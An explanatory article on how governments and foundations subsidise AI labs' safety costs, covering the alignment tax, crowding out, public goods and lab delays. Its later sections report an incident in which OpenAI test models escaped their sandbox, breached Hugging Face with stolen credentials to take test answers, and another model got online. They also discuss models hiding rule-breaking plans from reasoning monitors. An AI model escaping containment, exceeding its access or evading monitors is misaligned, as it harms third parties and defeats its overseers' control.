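# Public and philanthropic subsidy of AI safety costs

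## What safety costs a lab and how outsiders pay for it

Public and philanthropic subsidy of AI safety is payment by governments, foundations and other outsiders for safety work that benefits the companies building the most capable AI. People in the field call these companies labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety work here means any effort to stop an AI system from doing harm, whether the system acts in a way nobody intended or somebody uses it for something like a cyberattack. Labs do and pay for much of this work themselves, but some of it comes from outside. For example, a university publishes a training method, a government body tests a model, or a foundation pays for software that any developer may download. The outsiders hope this will make AI safer, but that is open to dispute, because a lab that gets safety work for free may simply keep the money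 it would have spent, or build faster.

A lab's safety cost is everything it gives up to make a system safe: money, computing power (compute), staff, time and lost sales. Most writers on the subject call this an alignment tax or safety tax, where alignment is the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. The word "tax" is a little misleading, since no authority levies it and much of it is never billed. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where much of the field's vocabulary developed, counts developer time, extra compute and weaker performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. At the maximum, making the system safe destroys its usefulness, leaving a choice between an unsafe system and none. Real systems presumably fall between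 these extremes.

### Fixed costs and running costs

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned version of the same model. A development tax consists of researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into one fit for release. These categories are based on what the lab gives up, but for subsidy it matters more how often the lab has to pay and whether anyone else can use what it paid for.

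A fixed cost is a safety cost paid once for something many can use, such as a research result or a testing tool. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings. By his own rough estimate, this work cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, and he thought most of it would have cost about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The first pass through the whole procedure took about nine months, but once the data and code existed, three months were enough to produce a pretty good model.

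A running cost is one that a lab bears each time it trains or releases a model and, for some safeguards, each time a customer sends a request. One example is the cost of Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates this cost by counting the tokens (short pieces of text) that each classifier reads and writes for an exchange, then applying Anthropic's prices for a model of that size. The researchers judged the extra cost on real traffic to be small, but it continues for as long as the classifiers run. Leike suggests measuring performance taxes in a similar way, by how much more compute the aligned model needs to recover the performance it lost. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it has to produce four answers on a tenth of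 its tasks, the tax is 30 per cent by the same rule (Leike writes 40, which counts the original answer as well).

How much a costly safeguard adds to a lab's costs depends on how widely the lab uses it. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated* (2026) argues that a lab could reserve expensive, very safe systems for tasks that carry a risk of catastrophe, which make up fewer than 1 per cent of the total. This answers the usual objection that a competitor without costly safeguards can charge less. If the safe system costs ten times as much per task, using it for every task adds 900 per cent to the bill, while using it for one task in a hundred adds 9 per cent. The lab would have to know which tasks carry the risk.

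Fixed and running costs are not always easy to separate. In *Safety Tax Functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes "once-and-done" problems from ongoing ones. Error-correcting codes settled the problem of noisy signals and now cost next to nothing to apply. Computer security has no such solution, since each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Cotton-Barratt thinks many problems are a mixture, requiring one large effort and then a smaller one indefinitely. AI safety may turn out worse than that. Leike expects that at some point more capable models will stop responding to the techniques that worked on their predecessors, which would mean paying the fixed cost of research again.

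### Paying the tax and reducing it

In a 2020 talk, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax, which are to get someone to pay it and to reduce it. According to the entry on the term on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the first can mean persuading a single developer to pay or arranging coordination so that a whole group pays together. To reduce the tax, researchers can advance kinds of AI that are already easy to align, so that developers lose less by choosing them, or make the prevailing kinds easier to align.

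Subsidies can either reduce the alignment tax or pay part of it. A foundation that funds research into a cheaper alignment method reduces the tax for every lab, and the reduction lasts as long as the method works, even after the grant ends. A government that tests a lab's new model for free pays part of the tax without reducing it, and has to pay again for the next model.

Even when a subsidy reduces the tax, the lab must still pay what remains. LessWrong describes the aim as getting the extra cost low enough that developers are willing to bear it, so a subsidy changes what a lab does only if it brings the cost down to that threshold. Suppose a safe version of a product costs 10 more than the unsafe one and the lab will pay 4. Research that cuts the difference to 6 doesn't change what the lab sells, but research that cuts it to 3 leads the lab to sell the safe version. The threshold may be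 low in a competitive market. Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who buy access to a model can easily switch to another.

### Five channels

A subsidy here is an outsider's payment for safety work that benefits a lab, even if the money goes to someone else, as it usually does.

Research grants pay for the search for new methods. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper advising public-interest funders, list the National Science Foundation in the United States, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in Britain and private foundations among the funders. Universities, non-profit institutes and individual researchers receive the money, and a lab that reads the published results avoids a fixed cost. The lab would have wanted some of these results anyway. Guest and colleagues point out that the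 same technique often makes a system both safer and more useful. For example, training on human ratings improved models' summaries of text and also taught models to decline harmful requests. They advise funders to look for work with a high ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. One of their candidates is deliberately producing a failure, such as deception, in a model under laboratory conditions so that researchers can study it.

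Free testing subsidizes a lab by providing a service, usually funded by taxpayers through a safety institute. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff look for dangerous abilities in a model, or for ways around its safeguards, and tell the lab what they found. Because every new model needs a new round of tests, free testing mainly reduces the lab's running costs. The lab still has to arrange access and fix any problems the testers find.

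Compute grants provide free or discounted computing power, or access to a model, for safety research. They typically come from governments and cloud companies and go to academics and non-profits who could seldom afford experiments on large models. They help labs much as research grants do, because someone else pays a fixed cost of the research. Labs also make such grants, but these are part of their own safety costs.

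The sponsor of a prize, such as a foundation or government agency, announces a problem and a sum of money, and pays only the entrants who solve it best. The losers cover their own expenses. A prize can relieve a lab of a fixed cost if it addresses a problem the lab has.

Open tools are free programs that anyone may use to test or monitor models. Governments and foundations pay engineers at institutes and non-profits to write them. For example, the UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, a framework for testing language models. A lab that adopts such a tool saves the fixed cost of writing its own, but its running costs don't change, because its staff must still adapt the tool to its systems and its computers must still run the tests on each new model.

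### Costs that outsiders can hardly reach

Organisations can share methods, test results and software with each other. A lab also loses time, sales, and the use of its own machines for its products, and nobody can easily make up those losses.

In a recent case, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the decision, and the company will wait longer if its safety work has not progressed enough by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more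 than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

That reasoning also explains why a subsidy cannot make up for the loss. A government could in principle pay Anthropic six weeks of revenue, but the money would not restore the company's position against a rival that had kept training, and that position is a large part of what it gave up. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.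 An outsider with the power to make every lab wait could relieve that pressure, though through regulation rather than subsidy.

A funder would also have trouble knowing what it was paying for. *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical commentary, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. If governments paid for delays, a lab could profit by planning early dates that it intended to miss. The commentary does accept that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October 2026 prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

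Refused sales are no easier to compensate. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. It had already held back a model named Mythos from February to June that year. Amodei estimates that this delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", but no one knows what customers would have paid in those months.

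Compute looks more replaceable because governments already give it away, but much of a lab's own safety work needs unreleased models that cannot run on just any machine. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make it harder for hackers to steal the weights, the numbers that determine how a model operates. Running the same models on donated machines with weaker protection would make the weights easier to steal. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. A foundation could cover their salaries but could not replace the work they would have done on the next product.

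The delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) also reports a note in which Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research continues and will recover part of the lost time. Outsiders can shorten later delays indirectly by publishing better methods, which reduce the weeks a lab needs to make a model safe, but the lab must still bear whatever delay remains.

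### How much an outside payment adds

Even where outsiders can pay, the sum they spend may differ from the sum they add. Suppose that outsiders spend an amount G on safety work, and that the lab, finding some of its own work unnecessary, cuts its own spending by a fraction c of that amount. Total effort then rises by

G − cG = (1 − c)G.

When outsiders give a lab a subsidy G for safety and the lab cuts its own safety spending by cG, the cut is called crowding out. Additionality is the share of the subsidy that adds to total safety spending, here 1 − c. If the subsidy is $100 million, total safety spending rises by the full $100 million when c = 0, by $50 million when c = 0.5, and by only $10 million when c = 0.9. In the last case, outsiders spend ten dollars for each extra dollar of safety work, and the lab has $90 million free for other purposes, which may include training a more powerful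 model.

The value of c can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative if outside work leads the lab to spend more, for instance if a free test finds a flaw that the lab then pays to fix. Guest and colleagues warn that public money for work that mainly makes systems more useful might just replace what developers would have done anyway, which would put c close to 1. Measuring c is hard because nobody observes what the lab would have spent without the subsidy.

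More safety effort does not necessarily reduce risk, because the lab may also change how fast it builds and what it releases. Guest and colleagues describe systems that safety work has made safe enough for the developer to want to release, but that are still too dangerous for their release to benefit society. This would be risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has reduced the downside of doing so.

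The size of a lab's sacrifice is also a poor guide to the gain in safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the model, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. This shorter wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over that research.

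People who disagree about subsidy disagree about the size of c, how labs respond to cheaper safety, and who ought to pay. Some hold that outside money buys safety that no lab would pay for, because most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Others think the money mostly replaces what labs would have spent anyway. Still others think subsidy can increase safety work without making anyone safer, because labs respond to the lower cost by taking more risk. Some argue that labs should pay for the safety of their own products, or at least accept conditions in return for help.

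## The case that outside money buys safety no lab would pay for

Proponents of this view argue that even a lab that weighs its own costs and benefits honestly will spend much less on safety than society would want, and that some useful work will never be worth any single lab's money. For such work, c (the fraction of an outside payment that a lab cuts from its own spending) would be close to zero, because the lab had planned to spend nothing.

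### Harm that falls on other people

Companies have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that these reasons apply to AI companies too, but such incentives work only when the company bears the cost of the harm. A car with faulty brakes can injure pedestrians who had no say in buying it. With AI, a harm such as a general loss of trust in online sources may be too diffuse to attribute to one company, and future generations cannot sue or switch to a competitor. A disaster may also be so large that neither the company nor its insurer could pay for it.

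A company has much less reason to spend on safety when an accident could do more damage than the company could pay for. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion might cause an accident that does $10 trillion of damage, and a $200 million safeguard would lower the chance of the accident by 0.01 percentage points. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected damage. But the lab can't lose more than it is worth, so it would save only $100 million in expectation and has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

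Much smaller harms can fall on outsiders too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The victims bear the harm, which is not part of the cost of developing the product.

Labs also endanger one another. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs racing through the last stages of AI development. A catastrophe at one lab destroys what all three stood to gain, but each counts only its own third of that loss when it decides how fast to go. It ignores losses to people outside the labs, so it presumably counts much less than a third of the total harm. However, if every lab devotes 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent, whereas a rule that slows all the labs reduces it to about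 4. The inputs are illustrative, but on these numbers most of the danger comes from speed, which research grants do not reduce.

### Knowledge that rivals can use

A lab that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, but its rivals can use whatever it publishes. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing that labs should have to release small versions of their large models, draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private actors invest too little in ideas because others can copy them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI safety. Safety research mostly produces algorithms and methods, which spread more easily than machinery, and the researcher has to pay for it long before it yields anything. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a model's provider may invest too little even in preventing everyday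 errors, such as toxic answers, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

A small example shows when this leads to a gap that outside money can fill. Suppose a testing tool costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each of five labs. A lab that built it alone would lose 6, so none does, although the tool would be worth 20 to the five together. In general, if C is the cost and v₁ to v₅ are the values to the labs, the gap appears when

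v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ < C < v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅.

A foundation that pays 10 for the tool and gives it away creates 20 of value for the labs. No lab had planned to spend anything, so c is zero. The foundation might need to spend only 7 if it offers that sum to one lab on condition that the lab builds and publishes the tool. The lab would then pay the remaining 3 for something worth 4 to it.

If the tool is instead worth 12 to one of the labs, perhaps because that lab has the most customers to lose after an accident, the lab will build it without help and come out 2 ahead. If it then shares the tool, the other four labs get 16 of value free, and a grant of 10 would only save the first lab money it was ready to spend. In that situation c is 1, and there is no case for a subsidy. If the lab keeps the tool to itself, there is still a case for paying it to publish, which might cost far less than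 10.

A funder cannot see these values, so a lab that values the tool at 12 has an incentive to act as though the figure were 4, in the hope that a foundation will pay.

A funder can look at what the work is for. Trout thinks labs will pay for safety that also makes a better product. Customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, so a lab that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage. Trout also doesn't expect labs to do enough exploratory research into new ways of building safe systems, as opposed to refinements of existing methods, and he calls public grants "essential" for filling that gap. He cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is evidence that experts see a shortage, but it doesn't show who would have paid for the missing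 work.

### Which parts of safety are public goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who haven't paid. Fish in the open ocean are not a public good because each catch leaves fewer for the next boat. Nor is an academic journal whose publisher can lock out non-subscribers. In the Oxford-led paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues consider whether AI safety is a global public good, as a stable climate is. They argue that markets may provide too little safety because a company pays the full cost of its precautions while the benefits spread to everyone. Each company or country can then hope to benefit from what others spend.

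A published training method fits the definition of a public good well, because any number of labs can use it at once and its inventors can't take it back. A lab's private safeguards don't fit. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, screen only Anthropic's traffic, and the company decides who else may use them. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, research funds and skilled staff are not public goods either, since an hour of chip time that goes to one project can't go to another. A compute grant therefore produces a public good only if the researchers publish what they learn.

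Private safeguards, which rivals can't copy, can still protect the public. If a classifier stops somebody from making a weapon, people who never used the model are safer, and nobody could exclude them from that benefit. A subsidy for such a safeguard may therefore be justified, because the lab does not pay for the harm to outsiders.

How a funder should spend its money also depends on how individual efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues describe "single best-shot" problems, where one breakthrough, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system is safe, would benefit everyone. It makes sense to concentrate money for these on the most promising team. In a "weakest link" problem, the least careful developer sets the level of risk, so spending money on the most careful lab does little to reduce it. Other problems, such as agreeing on testing standards, need contributions from many parties.

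The paper's case for subsidy comes with reservations. Its contributors note that much safety research also makes AI more capable, so publishing it may speed up the development it was supposed to make safer. They are less concerned about testing protocols and monitoring tools, which are easier to separate from capability. They also worry that calling safety a global public good could make it less clear what the leading labs are responsible for, and might discourage private investment if companies expect to pay for advances and then have to share them.

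### Work without a commercial return

Some safety work would bring a lab little revenue even if rivals could never copy it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of reliable public data on how fast AI is advancing, which Coefficient Giving pays the research institute Epoch AI to produce. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations, Coefficient Giving tells potential founders that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

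The 2025 article appeals to other rich donors and mostly discusses what they can add to Good Ventures' money. Good Ventures turns down some promising proposals, including some from conservative groups working on AI policy. Groups that advise politicians also benefit from funders who share their region or political leaning. Many grantees want no single donor to supply more than half their budget, so each dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. New donors may also spot opportunities that Coefficient Giving has overlooked. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile.

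Coefficient Giving also argues that the field is short of money. It estimates that the $9 billion to $15 billion donors gave to climate work in 2023 was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. For these reasons, it believes it can usually offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make.

The climate comparison shows that philanthropists were spending little on AI safety, but not how much labs were spending or would have spent. It is also already out of date, because a twentieth of the climate figure is $450 million to $750 million, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the comparable sums were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and staff time is now the main limit on its work.

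The argument for a wider range of donors has held up better. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, explains why good organisations can still be short of money. Some want funding from other donors, whose money is scarcer, and some are waiting for a grantmaker with time to look at their plans.

### Research that can contradict the labs

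A lab also has little reason to pay for work that might embarrass it. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a statement by the ARM Fund, which makes grants for safety research, argues that labs are tempted to play down catastrophic risks to sell their products, and to favour remedies that suit their finances. It says outside researchers can disagree with labs more comfortably. The fund adds that labs prefer research that suits their strengths, such as tests on their large models, and neglect areas such as alignment theory. It gives no figures, but says labs have adopted some methods that outsiders explored first.

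In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant meant OpenAI could call on investigators who did not depend on it for income, though letting them in was still OpenAI's decision.

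Money alone doesn't solve that problem. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that researchers should not have to choose "between independence and relevance", as they must if only the labs can offer the best models and enough computing power. He wants public and philanthropic money to support a research commons that provides these models and computing power, though companies would also have to contribute.

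The donors are not entirely independent either, because more and more of their wealth comes from the labs. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will be reluctant "to bite the hand that feeds them", which would leave little for groups that campaign to pause AI development. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Tuna and Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year to dispel the impression of a conflict of interest. They no longer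 stand to profit personally, but the amount they can give away still rises with Anthropic's value.

### Whether labs could pool their money

If five labs would each gain 4 from a tool that costs 10, they could split the cost equally, each paying 2 and coming out 2 ahead. But any three of them could also pay for it, at about 3.3 each, and still gain, so every lab can hope to be one of the two that pay nothing. An agreement that takes effect only if all five sign would largely remove that hope, and with so few labs it should not be impossible to negotiate.

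Labs do cooperate on safety to some extent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and runs a fund for independent safety research. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. But the forum's fund started with $10 million, while Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

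Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, may deter labs from cooperating more, even where the fear has little basis. The legal risk is greatest for agreements to pause development or keep prices up. Courts weigh the benefits of most other agreements against the harm to competition, so a jointly funded testing tool should be easier to defend. Trout would make labs pool funds by requiring them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they jointly own and that funds research for all of them. But he doubts such an insurer would support speculative new techniques with no bearing on its members' existing products.

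Pooling could therefore solve much of the copying problem, at least for tools that labs value. But it does not address harm to outsiders. Suppose the tool is worth only 1 to each lab but 30 to the public. The labs would contribute at most 5 between them, so the tool would not be built, even though it is worth 35 in all. Researchers who depend on the labs' pooled money would also lack the independence that the ARM Fund wants.

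### Whether funders choose well

Labs know their own models better than any foundation does, so an outside funder may pick worse projects than a lab would. That matters less if the lab would have funded nothing. In the original example, where a working tool is worth 20 and costs 10, a funder breaks even if half the tools it pays for turn out to be useless. The funder's results should be compared with whatever else the donor could have done with the money.

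However, a bad grant can increase risk as well as waste money. In 2017 Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million through their foundation to OpenAI, then a non-profit. A commenter on the 2026 recruiting post writes that the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asks for a public account of what went wrong. If the money helped create one of the leading competitors in the AI race, it may have added to the danger it was meant to reduce.

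Coefficient Giving has since sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the funder approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if powerful AI is close, but it leaves less time to catch mistakes. Having several funders gives some protection against the mistakes of any one of them. While Coefficient Giving was slow to expand its technical research grants, the separate AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making such grants.

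## The case that outside money replaces what labs would have spent

Critics of subsidy think that much of what foundations and governments pay for is safety work that labs would have funded themselves, because labs have commercial reasons to buy it. For example, a lab will build a testing tool that costs 10 if the tool is worth 12 to it. An outsider who supplies this kind of work mostly saves the lab money. A stronger version of the argument, from 2026, is that visible failures lead labs to spend more and governments to regulate more, so outsiders who prevent the failures may also prevent these responses.

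### What labs would buy anyway

A lab that cares only about profit spends on safety to protect its brand and avoid lawsuits and regulation. It stops when another dollar spent on safety would earn no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a foundation pays for data that trains models to refuse harmful requests, the lab gains less from spending its own next dollar on that work. It then moves money to capabilities until the returns are equal again, which leaves total safety roughly where it started.

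The critics think such gifts may even do harm, since a lab can spend what it saves on building AI faster, and a published method saves money at every lab that uses it. They think the harm is small because safety budgets are small, and they would count the saving as a benefit if it went to a company they trusted to act for the good of humanity.

They also make an exception for work that matters for preventing catastrophe but does little for a lab's commercial interests, such as ambitious attempts to align systems far more capable than today's. Another exception is work that a lab would have done anyway but that people who care about catastrophe may do better. A lab that wants only good test results might train away the visible signs of a problem and leave a model that has learned to deceive. The practical advice for funders is to avoid anything a lab would probably produce itself within a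 couple of months.

The critics don't think donors have wasted much money this way so far, because until recently labs had little commercial reason to pay for work on catastrophic risks. If they are right, the crowding-out fraction c has been rising, and older grants will make subsidy look more effective than it is now.

Some researchers think the premise that safety teams merely serve a lab's sales is largely wrong about OpenAI and very wrong about Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But even a lab that sincerely wants safety can cut its spending when somebody else does the work, though it might put the savings into another safety project instead of a faster product.

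### Spending that follows incidents

The critics' second equilibrium concerns how worried people are. When an AI system does something alarming, labs, governments and the public worry more about the risk. Labs then spend more on safety, and governments pass rules requiring them to do so. Alarming events become less frequent, worry fades, and effort eventually falls. The process works like a thermostat, but it is slow and uneven and can overshoot. It also responds only to what people can see. A model that hides its aims causes no alarm, so the effort that seems adequate may be far too little.

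If labs adjust their safety spending in response to incidents, outside money may not raise total safety effort in the long run, even when it pays for work no lab would have bought. The extra work prevents an incident that would have led labs to spend more. Only donors rich enough to fund more safety than labs would have produced in response to incidents could avoid this problem.

Whether the lost warning matters depends on how dangerous AI has become. As long as AI systems could not take over the world even if unrestrained, the critics consider incidents survivable and useful, so they think suppressing them could be slightly harmful. Once systems could take over unless restrained, restraints become essential, and most warnings will be takeover attempts that a lab catches internally. A lack of safety may then show up as a takeover, too late to serve as a warning.

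This reasoning leads to the odd advice that researchers should develop methods for restraining untrustworthy models, but that labs should perhaps not use them yet and researchers might keep some of them secret. Nobody knows when restraints will become essential, and the critics concede that it could be soon. Labs also need time to install them. A funder who waits for an incident to change policy is betting that it will be large enough to do so but small enough to contain, and the people it injures have no say in that decision.

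The harm from suppressing warnings is also limited by how labs respond to incidents. Without outside help, small incidents would come earlier and prompt labs to do the work that prevents larger ones, so a large incident that served as a warning might never have happened anyway. Outsiders can also raise alarm without an incident, for instance by showing in an experiment that a model will deceive its users.

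The critics would rather fund political advocacy and research into how to verify an AI treaty. One objection is that technology companies will also adjust to advocacy, by lobbying harder against a better-funded opponent. The critics accept this, but point out that lobbying costs the companies money, whereas free safety work saves them money. They also expect each additional dollar of lobbying to achieve less than the last, particularly because the public distrusts technology companies.

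### The breach at Hugging Face

The critics' main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and left off the filters it applies for customers. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal program, Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access.

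The models then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to break into its servers, and took the answers from its database. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious data set and involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the attack.

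OpenAI immediately paused all work in its research clusters where its most capable models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and began requiring stronger isolation for programs that a model had written.

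OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the breach, it mainly monitored internal use of its best models and their reinforcement learning, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools by models at least as capable as Sol. Automated systems are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers, so a test that needs $1 million of compute needs roughly another $200,000 for monitoring. OpenAI writes that securing its research environments has brought "great cost and delays".

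These measures did not prevent the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get online. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed isolated research environments and close monitoring of internal use among the company's safeguards, so the changes have lasted at least three months.

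Some of the money went elsewhere. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in compute to build cyber defences. In September OpenAI promised organisations such as water utilities and community banks $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The subsidy may help them resist attacks, and it also brings OpenAI customers, but it does not make OpenAI's own models safer.

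### How far the breach supports the argument

OpenAI greatly increased its safety effort after a visible failure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the company moving resources towards safety. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety work, told reporters that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*).

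But OpenAI gives a second cause for the extra spending. On 7 August it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in line with that policy. Some of the extra spending would therefore have happened without the breach, though nobody outside the company can tell how much. This weakens the claim that preventing an incident prevents the lab's response, because the lab's own tests can prompt a response too.

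If a donor had paid in June for a security audit that found the flaw in Artifactory, the models might have stayed inside their test environment, and OpenAI might have put off extending its monitoring. But the finding about Astra came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and another model got online in September through an unrelated mistake. The audit would more likely have delayed the response by weeks than prevented it. The delay might have been much longer if the models had been less capable or the lab had tested less.

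The evidence for the political half of the thermostat is weaker. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* reports that a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of the leading companies asking them to stop developing AI. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the breach implied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training, slows development pace amid safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

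The breach also illustrates the critics' warning that effort goes toward visible dangers. OpenAI now relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Business Standard notes that a model may omit its plans to break rules from that reasoning, and that OpenAI officials acknowledge open questions about the method. If monitoring catches clumsy misbehaviour but misses careful misbehaviour, the number of incidents will fall faster than the danger.

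### The neutrality result

In the 1980s, economists worked out a general version of the displacement argument for people who contribute voluntarily to a shared good. *The Private Provision of a Public Good* (Warr, 1983) showed that when individuals all contribute to a single public good, moving income from one to another does not change the total they contribute. This neutrality result holds even if they value the good differently and would give away different shares of an extra dollar. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that it holds for small transfers between contributors, but that larger transfers change who contributes and therefore the total.

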